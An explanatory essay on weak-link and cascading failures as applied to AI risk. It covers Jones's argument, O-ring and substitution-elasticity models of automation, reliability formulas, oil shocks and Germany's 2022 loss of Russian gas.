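# Weakest-Link and Cascading Failures in Catastrophic Risk from Advanced Technology

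## The argument and its terms

Many systems that people rely on fail if any essential part fails. In a weakest-link failure, one such part fails and the system's output falls to zero or close to it. In a cascading failure, the failure of one part causes others to fail or makes their failure more likely. Engineers study both kinds of failure in power grids and aircraft. Economists use a related idea to explain why one poor or slow step can hold back a firm or a whole economy. In 2026 Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business, applied that idea to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI).

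Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that automating intelligence may speed up economic growth, but expects "weak links" to delay the acceleration, because the large gains arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. He also writes that weak links "may actually speed up the risks", since damage to one link of a chain can be very harmful. For example, a bad actor could hack a financial system or a virology laboratory with an AI that is better than any human at software engineering. The essay was first a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and then appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The journal's managing editor, Taylor (2026), reprinted the abstract, which includes the claim about risks, in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*.

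Jones put the point more fully in a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up for the business school in June. If seventeen links in a chain of twenty were infinitely strong, the chain would still bear only what the other three could bear. If any one of the twenty broke, the whole chain would be useless. His examples this time were the electricity grid and an attacker who sets every balance at a bank to zero.

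He also said he had changed his mind. His simulations of economic growth put the big gains decades away, and at first he found this reassuring because his children would have twenty or thirty years to adapt to a new job market, and an AI able to build a dangerous virus would presumably take as long to arrive, delayed by the same weak links. Then he realized that the delay applies only to the good outcomes. He said he is probably more worried than he was a year earlier. He still held the older view in *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a talk he gave at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in September 2025. In it he treated bottlenecks as a reason to expect slow growth and discussed terrorists with chatbots much later, as a separate subject. By May 2026, he had combined the two subjects in slides for another talk, under the heading "Weak links and safety" (Jones, 2026).

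Few people argue this way about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, gives a rough idea of how few. It traces the fear of runaway technology to ten speakers, but finds only one who reasons that many things must go right for a complex system to work, while one can make it fail.

### The premises

Written out in full, with the steps that Jones leaves implicit, the argument has six premises and a conclusion.

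1. Much of what people value comes from systems with many essential parts.
2. Improving some of the parts therefore gains little until the rest improve too.
3. For the same reason, losing one part can cost most of the output.
4. Failures can coincide, or spread from one part to another.
5. They can do so faster than people respond.
6. Advanced technology makes essential parts easier to break, or creates new parts that many systems share.
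7. So severe harm may come before the large benefits, and preparation must come first.

Jones supplies the first three premises. In slides from February 2026, Jones (2026) lists the supply chains that broke down during Covid-19 and the machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, that manufacture computer chips. Taylor's blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives a more everyday example, a car in which some parts could perhaps withstand 300 miles an hour but the parts that could not would limit its speed. The standard example for the third premise is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after record cold made its O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of its booster rockets, brittle enough to leak. Jones told his interviewer that each seal cost about $25.

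The fourth and fifth premises need support from outside the chain metaphor. When a chain snaps, it drops its load and the damage ends, but real systems depend on one another, so one failure can cause others. *The Damage We're Not Attending To*, a Nautilus essay written during the pandemic, describes how a single viral mutation led within a few months to a crash in financial markets, the suspension of football in Spain and a flour shortage in the United Kingdom.

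Without the sixth premise, the argument would apply to any complicated society in any century and would give no reason to expect more trouble now. It is also the most disputed premise. On computers, Jones thinks we may already have passed the threshold. He told his interviewer that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, seems able to hack as well as the best human. Biology is less settled. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) lists advances in AI and biology, geopolitical tension and a weakened American public health sector among the trends that raise the danger of a man-made pathogen, but adds that experts hotly debate how large the danger is. On new shared parts, *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, warns that AI connects domains that used to be separate, so a technical fault or an attack in one can spread to another. One of its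 interviewees, a specialist in food and water security, said that relying too heavily on any one technique reduces a farm's resilience.

A simplified calculation shows why harm could come before the full benefit. Suppose that an AI learns twenty tasks, one for each link of Jones's chain, at random dates over the next forty years. The full benefit requires all twenty tasks, and the AI learns the last one in about year 38 on average. Suppose also that learning a task brings the power to wreck the matching link. Harm then requires only the first task, which the AI learns in about year two on average. The gap between these two dates grows with the number of links in the chain.

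The conclusion depends mainly on the second supposition, which is open to challenge. Skill at a task is different from the power to destroy it, and some person or system has to use that power. Defenders may get the same skill first and use it to repair the weak link, strengthening the system early. Jones is therefore right to say "may". The structure of these systems leaves room for early harm and little room for early abundance, but that is a weaker conclusion than a forecast.

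### The terms, in one hospital

A hospital needs power, water, staff and patient records. Each is an essential part, meaning that without it the hospital can treat almost nobody. Engineers call this a series system, one that fails if any one of its parts fails. The weak link is whichever essential part currently limits what the whole system can produce or withstand. If the hospital has enough nurses for forty patients and enough electricity for four hundred, its staff are the weak link, and adding a second power line will not let it treat more patients. During a blackout, the power supply becomes the weak link.

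Redundancy means spare parts or routes that can do the same job if the first one fails. A diesel generator is redundancy for a hospital's power line, and printed charts are a poorer sort of redundancy for the computer that holds its records. Spares matter to Jones's argument because they separate two premises that look inseparable. The generator doesn't raise the number of patients on an ordinary day, so the second premise, about slow gains, still holds. But it keeps the hospital running through a power cut, so the third, about the cost of losing one part, may fail. An economy can be full of bottlenecks and still withstand the loss of one part. How well it does so depends on its spares, which can't be inferred from its growth rate.

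Spares can fail along with the parts they back up. If the hospital keeps its generator in the basement beside the switchgear for the mains, a flood can ruin both. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail because of one shared cause, without one part bringing down the next. In a cascade, each failure helps to produce the one after it. For example, the mains supply fails, so the electric pumps stop and the taps run dry. The staff can then no longer sterilise instruments, so the surgeons send their patients to the next hospital, which fills up and starts turning people away.

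Both failures may leave the building dark, but their remedies differ. Moving the generator upstairs protects it from the flood, while giving the pumps their own supply breaks the cascade at its second step. AI systems can fail in either way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the equivalent of the flooded basement, in which institutions relying on shared models or infrastructure may suffer correlated failures where separate ones would have failed one at a time. *Expert Assessment* describes the cascade, in which one model's biased output becomes the input of other models and carries the error into them.

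Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, communications, finance and health care, whose disruption seriously harms a society. The hospital belongs to one of these systems and uses the others. Power is a single part from the hospital's perspective, but for the electricity company it is an entire system with its own essential parts. Where the boundary is drawn also changes how fragile a system appears. The hospital is a series system when considered alone, but it is partly redundant when considered as one of thirty in a region, because ambulances can drive on to the next hospital if that one still has power.

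Of Jones's two examples, the financial system fits this vocabulary better than the virology laboratory. A financial system is critical infrastructure because if payments stop, a hospital cannot pay its suppliers or nurses, and all the work that depends on payment is lost. Most people would never notice if a virology laboratory closed for a month. The danger there is that a pathogen escapes, so the parts that matter are the safeguards that contain it. Accidents show that a small gap can be enough. A Hoover Institution paper on biosecurity describes a case in which smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory, presumably through an air duct, and killed a woman whose doctors, not expecting smallpox, had first treated her for chicken pox. In 1979 a secret Soviet bioweapons plant accidentally released anthrax spores, and 66 people died. Neither case involved hacking, but they suggest that the chain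 metaphor covers two kinds of failure, the loss of something useful and the release of something harmful, and that evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Faster, larger, irreversible

Jones's argument directly supports only the claim that harm comes faster than benefit. Discussions of technological danger often conflate this claim with two others, that the harm is larger than the benefit and that nobody can undo it.

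"Faster" has two senses. Harm may come sooner, which is the sense used in the toy calculation and the conclusion. It may also unfold quickly once it has begun, which is the sense used in the fifth premise, so that the hospital's engineers are still looking for the fault when the water stops. A failure can come early but spread slowly enough to leave time to contain it, or begin forty years from now and be over in minutes. The case for preparing in advance is strongest where harm would both come early and unfold quickly.

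If only output counts, the benefits may be larger than the harms. Losing a link can eliminate at most everything the system now produces, while a fully automated economy could, on Jones's account, produce many times as much. The harms become larger chiefly when people die, and then the comparison depends on how one weighs lives against income. In his 2025 talk, Jones asked how large a one-time chance of killing everyone on Earth people should accept if AI also raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Under a standard assumption in economics, that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the answer is about one in three, which shocked Jones himself. Economists describe how quickly extra income loses its value with a curvature parameter, which equals 1 in that case. At a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk drops to 2%, and at 3 it drops to half a percent.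 But if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 3 rises to one in four, because people are then weighing lives against lives rather than against income.

Those figures come from what Jones calls a toy model and should not be taken as policy, but they do show that the relative size of harm and benefit depends on assumptions about welfare. The calculation does not involve weak links, so accepting or rejecting the premises about chains does not settle whether the gamble is worth taking.

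A fast or large loss does not have to be permanent. A bank that keeps sound offline copies of its accounts can restore balances that an attacker has set to zero, though the disruption in the meantime may be severe. The Great Depression pulled American incomes far below their long-run trend, yet, as Jones remarked in the interview that McDowell wrote up, they were back on it within a decade. The spread of a contagious virus is harder to reverse. Whether harm is reversible depends on what broke and what survived to repair it, and we cannot determine either by counting essential parts.

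Three levels of harm therefore need separate names. In an outage, the hospital loses power and shuts for a day. People may die, but the society around it keeps functioning and repairs the fault. A global catastrophe is severe worldwide harm to human life or welfare from which recovery may still be possible. For example, hospitals across many countries might go without power or staff for months, and millions of people might die. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki divide this last category into extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never reverse, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen without any acute disaster, even amid prosperity.

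Each step from one level to the next needs further argument. Populations live far apart in different circumstances, and some can adapt after severe disruption, so financial collapse or a communications failure does not by itself imply human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the route to extinction as a series of transitions: a hazard has real effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then recovery fails as well. They ask for separate evidence for each transition. Jones's twenty-link chain mainly concerns the early transitions, where a local break becomes a widespread loss, and gives no reason to think that people would be unable to replace the broken link.

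## Why gains from a technology arrive slowly

Jones's second premise is that improving some parts of a system gains little until the rest improve too. This builds on a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, which he called the O-ring theory. Jones writes that the Challenger accident partly inspired the theory (quoted in Taylor's blog Conversable Economist, 2026).

In Kremer's model, making a product takes several tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Flawless work has a q of 1, and a worker whose mistakes destroy a twentieth of the value has a q of 0.95. Output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

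Output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Twenty workers at 0.95 each deliver only about 36% of the product's potential value, although none of them is bad at the job. Replacing one of them with a perfect worker raises the figure to 38%. Because the values multiply, a careful worker is also worth more among careful colleagues, who leave more value to protect. Kremer used this to help explain why workers earn so much more in some countries than in others.

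Partial improvement raises output more in Kremer's formula than in Jones's chain. If seventeen of the twenty workers become perfect, output rises from 36% of its potential to 86%. The gain is limited because nobody can do better than flawless work. Without that ceiling, a machine that did one task a thousand times better would multiply total output by a thousand. The tasks have to combine in another way for seventeen infinitely strong links to make little difference.

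### A formula for weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine them like this:

Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + … + αₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done. The α terms are weights for the importance of each task, and Z stands for everything else that affects productivity, such as better product quality. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. (The paper has a continuous range of tasks and so uses an integral, but the logic is the same.)

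A second equation describes how each task gets done:

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

Kᵢ is the machinery assigned to task i, Lᵢ is the labour, and the two ψ terms are how much one unit of each can do. The plus sign means that machines and workers are interchangeable within a task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from workers to machines. The tasks themselves cannot easily replace each other.

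When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the formula behaves much like the average speed of a journey. Suppose that a traveller spends 2% of a trip in a taxi and the rest on a train. An instantaneous taxi would shorten the trip by 2%, however fast the train was. At σ = 0.5 the resemblance is exact. The gain from unlimited output of some tasks follows in four steps:

1. Put the tasks that are about to become unlimited in one group and all the others in a second group. Leaving out Z, which doesn't change, Y^ρ = a + b, where a and b are the two groups' contributions to the sum.
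2. In a competitive market, the share of GDP that buyers pay for the first group, s, equals a/(a + b). So b = (1 − s)Y^ρ.
3. Let the first group's output grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, a shrinks to zero, and only b remains.
4. New output therefore satisfies Y_new^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ, which gives Y_new/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or only about 2%, the figure in the slides for Jones's May 2026 talk. Jones equates a third of one per cent of GDP with $100 billion, so the gain would be about $600 billion a year.

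The result is very sensitive to σ, as the formula shows when applied to three shares of GDP:

| Share of GDP made unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

As σ approaches 1 the gain becomes infinite, which is Kremer's multiplication without its ceiling.

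The table helps interpret a figure that has been repeated without its assumptions. In his summary of Jones's journal article, Taylor reports that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up 50% of economic inputs. He calls the calculation illustrative and gives no value for σ. If Jones used the same formula, σ must be about 0.2. With σ at 0.5, GDP would double. The March draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper has a similar example in which cognitive work is a third of GDP, σ is 0.3, and the gain is about 18% (19% before rounding down). The 19% should not be read as a forecast, because σ is uncertain and a modest change in it would multiply the gain several times.

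The formula also holds the other tasks fixed, which makes the gains look smaller than they would be. If machines did all cognitive work, millions of people would be free to do something else, but the calculation omits what they would produce. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and can improve the service by spending more time understanding the client and testing a strategy. Similarly, the 2% for software covers only the tasks that software does today. Firms with unlimited free software would try to use it for tasks that people do now, and the formula omits that gain.

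### Simulating the next fifty years

To estimate how quickly the remaining tasks might be automated, Jones and Tonetti let their model determine the pace of automation. A fixed share of output goes to research, which produces ideas. These ideas improve machines more on some tasks than on others, and firms automate more tasks as machines become cheaper to use than workers. Output then rises, which funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. It is slowed by the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At a given level of research spending, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the flow of new ones to a quarter.

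Automating a task brings almost no gain at first. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so its costs that day stay the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. In the paper's accounts of the American private business sector, machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. By its calculations, if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving at the same pace, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, because the tasks not yet automated would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

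Most of the inputs to the simulations come from official statistics on output, wages and capital. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. The estimates they cite of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole range from 0.3 to 0.7. Those estimates allow for firms automating more tasks, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ. They also assume that people improve by 0.5% a year at the tasks they still perform, a figure they chose "via introspection".

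The statistics don't show which tasks firms had automated, or when, so the estimates come from Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool from OpenAI. It was asked to list a hundred or more essential tasks in a given industry that people could in principle perform, such as engine assembly in car making, and then to estimate how far firms had automated each one at intervals of about a decade. The averaged answers put the share of tasks automated across private business at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

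Jones and Tonetti's estimate of how much faster machines improve than people depends heavily on the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported. When they halve that rate, the gap falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and planned to improve it.

The March draft has two main simulations. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the economy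 would hit some limit that the model leaves out.

Even in the fast simulation, growth takes about four decades to explode, because the last weak links hold it back until they are automated. In the slow simulation, growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of tasks permanently. After that, full automation makes growth explode, whereas if people keep the 3%, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they get better at the remaining work.

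The model's long-run predictions are much less certain than its near-term ones. Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly the flywheel feeds itself, which is measured by a number called Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. The March calibration for private business puts Φ at 0.95, but the January calibration put it above 1. This revision changed the long-run prediction from explosive to steady growth, while the extra income predicted for 2060 fell only from 19% to 13%. The faster simulation also changed, and its growth rate for 2040 had risen to 13% by the time Jones gave his talks later in the spring.

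### Evidence from outside the model

Computers provide the best independent test of whether σ is below 1. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted their spending towards it as its price collapsed, and computers' share of income would have grown. In American private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of value added during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but it has fallen to 3.0% since 2000. A falling share, even as computers spread throughout the economy, is what we would expect if weak links limit the gains from computing.

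That evidence concerns machines that follow instructions. Jones observes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. An AI system that could make that decision would remove a weak link that has persisted through seventy years of faster arithmetic. We therefore cannot use the share of income going to older computers to predict how many such links AI will remove.

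Overall economic growth is harder to interpret. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet did not visibly change that trend. This may mean that weak links limited the gains from each invention, or that growth would have slowed without a steady supply of new ones, a possibility Jones raises in his slides.

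Some of the delay is unrelated to σ. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, draws on the historian Paul David's work to show how slowly American factories reorganised around electric power. Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but factories did not complete the transition until the 1940s. Firms were slow to adopt electric power, whereas the gains from computers were disappointing even after nearly everyone had adopted them. A forecast for AI has to allow for both delays, but Jones and Tonetti's model mainly covers the second, because firms in the model switch to machines as soon as doing so is profitable.

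Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes early research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who find no widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work. A small effect on total employment is consistent with weak links, although employment is an indirect measure of output. It can also hide a large effect on one group, and the shortfall among these young workers has appeared well before any acceleration in growth.

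The same logic applies within a single occupation, such as radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are more radiologists today, and their pay is higher, because they do much more than read scans. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does their entire job.

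Gains from AI could come in jumps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues model work as a series of steps and find that the steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent. When the steps AI could do are scattered through a job, people give it fewer of them, probably because every handover between person and machine takes time. An AI that can do only alternate steps therefore saves little, but a better model that can also do the steps in between can run the whole sequence. Slow gains so far are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that later gains will be slow.

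### How long the bottlenecks last

Most critics accept that bottlenecks exist but argue that Jones and Tonetti make them last too long. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. It attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. It predicts that machines will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade, while the slow calibration implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti suggest that tasks such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building will need people for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will be able to do such tasks by about 2030 wherever growth depends on them.

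The blog's author fairly criticises the data, which end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector. The author thinks that AI systems began to carry over what they learn from one task to another about a decade ago, but that the change is still too small to have much effect on those figures. The blog's own forecast, however, relies on a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which shows AI completing increasingly long tasks. The author claims that the pattern extends to physical work, a step that needs evidence. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent, because robot cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, more than twenty years ago, in 2005.

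Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This seems wrong as stated, because if robots did all the work, something else would be scarce. The blog itself mentions energy, and Taylor adds land, natural resources and the pace of organisational and political change. The same formula would then apply to energy, and σ would determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else. A narrower version of the objection still holds. In the model, people improve at the tasks they still perform by only 0.5% a year, and a society with capable robots could probably build power stations much faster than that, so energy would still limit growth but the limit would ease more quickly.

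Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, looks instead at the structure of the model, in which each new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real inventors, however, have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding production back. The best reply is that inventors have always had these reasons, because scarce tasks commanded high prices throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti studied. Their historical averages therefore already include inventors' efforts to get round those tasks. Coey's point changes the forecast only if AI makes these efforts more successful than they used to be. Coey thinks it might, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

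The method used to measure automation strengthens this objection. ChatGPT was told to list only tasks that an industry performed both in 1950 and today. The model allows for new ways of doing an old task, such as tilling soil with a satellite-guided tractor instead of an ox. But the list leaves out any task that became unnecessary because engineers redesigned a product. The method therefore cannot show how often firms get around a bottleneck by eliminating the task, which may be the cheapest way to do it.

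Coey also proposes adding "digital workers", AI systems that people could build in any number, to each task alongside machines and people. They would make labour plentiful wherever they could do the job. Jones and Tonetti can answer that their machines already play this part, and that the outcome depends on the tasks digital workers still do very badly. Their answer is weaker to Coey's suggestion that AI could make people better at the bottleneck tasks without replacing them. The model rules this out by treating workers and machines as pure substitutes within a task, and Jones and Tonetti chose the slow rate at which human workers improve by introspection. If an AI adviser helped nurses and electricians to improve by 2% a year, the bottleneck would loosen four times as fast.

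None of these critics offers a fully worked alternative, as Coey concedes. Jones is also cautious about his own perspective, which he calls "inherently speculative" and likely to be wrong in many respects, in a passage that Kling quotes. The two sides disagree chiefly about dates. Both expect large gains once machines can do nearly everything, but the proposed dates for that range from about 2030 to beyond the end of the century. If the early dates are right, anyone hoping to use the delay to prepare will have almost no time.

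GDP is also a narrow measure of benefit. Taylor suggests that AI's effects on health could matter more to people than its effects on growth, if it helps researchers make faster progress against cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's. A cure depends on laboratory work, clinical trials, manufacturing and doctors who prescribe it, but these are far fewer steps than it takes to transform a whole economy, including its kindergartens and building sites. Some of the most valuable gains could therefore come early.

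## Why the loss of one part can stop a whole system

Engineers have a formula for systems that need all their parts, and it has the same form as Kremer's. A part's reliability, r, is the probability that it works throughout a given period, such as a year. If parts fail independently of one another, the reliability of a series system is the product of theirs:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a machine has 1,000 essential parts, each with a 99.9% chance of lasting the year, the whole machine has only about a 37% chance of lasting the year. Making one part perfect would raise that chance by less than 0.05 percentage points, but if that part failed, the machine would stop.

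In 1939 the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull built a theory of the strength of materials that treated a solid as a chain of small pieces, which breaks when its weakest piece breaks. A large specimen has more pieces than a small one and is more likely to contain a serious flaw, so a long rod tends to snap under a lighter load than a short rod of the same material and thickness.

Backups help because the part and its backup must both fail before the system loses anything. For a part with one independent backup, the formula is:

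R = 1 − (1 − r)²

If a part and its backup each have a 99.9% chance of lasting a year, both will fail in only one year in a million on average. A machine built from 1,000 such pairs has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year. If the owner instead uses the 1,000 spare parts to build a second complete machine, the chance that at least one machine survives is only 60%, because a single failure can still stop either of them. Both results assume that a part and its backup fail independently, but a flooded basement can disable both at once.

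Engineers can assess a power grid this way by drawing its generators, lines and transformers, marking which are in series and which in parallel, and combining their failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that the method transfers poorly to modern AI. Nobody can break a neural network into components with known failure rates, and a capable system might fail in ways that its assessors left out of the diagram. The formulas are therefore more useful for studying the infrastructure that an AI might damage than the AI itself.

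### What a shortage costs

In these formulas a part either works or doesn't, but an economy can lose some of its fuel or software and keep the rest. The production formula that Jones and Tonetti use for gains also covers partial losses. Suppose that an input is worth 2% of output, that σ is 0.5 and that the supply of everything else stays the same. If a fraction x of the input remains, output relative to its old level is:

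Y_new/Y = 1/(0.98 + 0.02/x)

For other values of σ, the right-hand side becomes (0.98 + 0.02x^ρ)^(1/ρ). The table shows the results for five changes in supply. These are illustrative calculations, not Jones and Tonetti's own figures.

| Supply of the input | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +0.5% | +2% | no limit |
| Cut by half | −6% | −2% | −1% |
| Cut by 90% | −73% | −15% | −3% |
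| Cut by 99% | −97% | −66% | −4% |
| Cut completely | −100% | −100% | −4% |

With σ at 0.5, losing half the input lowers output about as much as an unlimited supply would raise it. The asymmetry that worries Jones appears only when the loss is nearly complete, and output does not fall by half until about 98% of the input is gone. With σ at 2, the asymmetry reverses. Losing the input entirely reduces output by only 4%, because other inputs can take its place, while an unlimited supply would raise output without limit.

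Jones's third premise, that losing one part can eliminate most of a system's output, therefore holds only if the part is hard to replace and nearly all of it is lost. An attacker who takes down half of a country's payment systems may do far less than half the damage of one who takes down all of them.

### Why an input's price is a poor guide to its importance

A well-known theorem in economics, published by Charles Hulten in 1978, appears to rule out such large effects from a small input. Under the theorem, if an industry becomes 1% less productive, the whole economy's productivity falls by 1% times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Walmart and electricity producers each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, which implies that the same loss of productivity in either would hurt the country equally.

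Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show why this is wrong for large setbacks. Hulten's rule is exact only for very small changes, and a large change can be treated as a series of small ones:

1. The supply of an input falls slightly, and output falls in proportion to the input's share of spending, as Hulten's rule predicts.
2. If the input is hard to replace, buyers bid up its price by a larger percentage than its quantity has fallen, so its share of spending rises.
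3. The next small fall in supply therefore does more damage than the first.
4. The total loss is larger than the original share suggested. Averaging the shares before and after the change gives a good approximation.

In the 2% example with σ = 0.5, the input's share of spending rises to 17% after a 90% cut and to 67% after a 99% cut, so a normally cheap input can take up most of people's spending when it becomes scarce.

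Baqaee and Farhi apply the averaging method to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, and the average of the two shares is 4.7%. They estimate that by 1980 oil production was 13% below its earlier trend. Under Hulten's rule, the loss would be 1.8% of 13%, or 0.23% of world output. Using the average share instead gives 0.61%. They admit that the size of the shock is open to dispute, but the ratio between the two results does not depend on it. The calculation leaves out other ways expensive oil hurts an economy, such as drivers cutting their spending on other things.

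They then simulated the American economy with 88 industries, excluding the government sectors. A large setback to oil and gas reduced output much more than a similar setback to retail trade, although the two industries have nearly the same sales. Almost every industry uses oil and gas, directly or indirectly. Oil and gas producers also buy relatively little from other industries, so sending them more supplies does less to increase production.

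In the same simulation, Baqaee and Farhi gave the industries random good and bad shocks of equal typical size. The bad shocks reduced output by more than the good ones raised it, so average output fell. Over four-year periods, the average loss was 1.3% of output when workers could not change industries and about 0.5% when they could move freely.

The result applies to industries, but the opposite tends to be true of individual firms. Losing a single firm usually does less damage than its sales suggest because its customers can switch to a competitor, as a bakery's customers usually can. A firm becomes essential when it has no close competitors. ASML, for example, has none in the most advanced chip-making machines.

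### The end of Russian gas

Germany provided an unusually direct test of these ideas in 2022. In 2021 it bought 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann and colleagues published a forecast that losing the Russian supply would leave German output 1% to 3% lower over the following year than it would otherwise be. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The chief executive of BASF, the world's largest chemical producer, asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

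Germany kept buying the gas, but Russia began to cut deliveries in June and stopped the flow through the main pipeline, Nord Stream 1, at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report in *The Power of Substitution* that German GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022 as a whole, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. They are defending their own side's forecast, but the GDP figures come from the national statistics office and are hard to reconcile with a collapse. A loss of 12% would mean that the German economy would have grown by about 12% without the gas cuts.

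The forecast depended on σ being low but not zero. Gas made up about 1% of German spending. If σ were zero, every product would need a fixed amount of gas, and a 20% cut in gas would reduce output by 20%. At σ = 0.05, the loss falls to 2.7%. Across a whole economy, buyers can switch to products that need less gas or to foreign producers who have more of it. People who knew the factories thought σ was about zero, which may have been correct for a single furnace. But the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can together behave like an economy in which σ is 1.

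BASF, for example, made much less ammonia at its main German site, since ammonia takes a great deal of gas to make. It made more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper, and bought more from other countries. A glassmaker switched its melting furnaces from gas to fuel oil. From July 2022 to March 2023, German industry used 26% less gas than in the same months of the previous three years, and households and small businesses used 17% less.

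Many Germans had feared that a lack of gas would stop the production of glass, then bottles, then medicines, until hospitals could no longer treat patients. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by almost 20%, but output in the rest of industry fell only slightly. Moll and colleagues conclude that their side had spent too much effort modelling such chains of shortages. They think its biggest omission was the effect of high energy prices on consumer spending, for which the original forecast allowed only a small safety margin.

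Not every substitute was available. In August 2022, members of the same group had expected power stations to cut their gas use by 45%. The stations cut it by only 2%, because French nuclear plants were producing less than usual and a drought had reduced hydropower.

Government policy could also have prevented much of the adaptation. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that such forecasts assume that prices still give people a reason to adapt, and that there are many examples of bad policy. Germany's relief scheme kept that reason. If the price of gas rose from 5 cents to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that kept using its usual 10,000 kilowatt-hours would see its bill rise from €500 to €2,500. A price cap of 12 cents would cut the bill to €1,200, but the household would then save only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it did without. The German scheme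 instead paid a fixed credit based on past use, in this case €1,040, which would cover just over half of the increase. The household would still save the full 25 cents per kilowatt-hour by turning down the heating.

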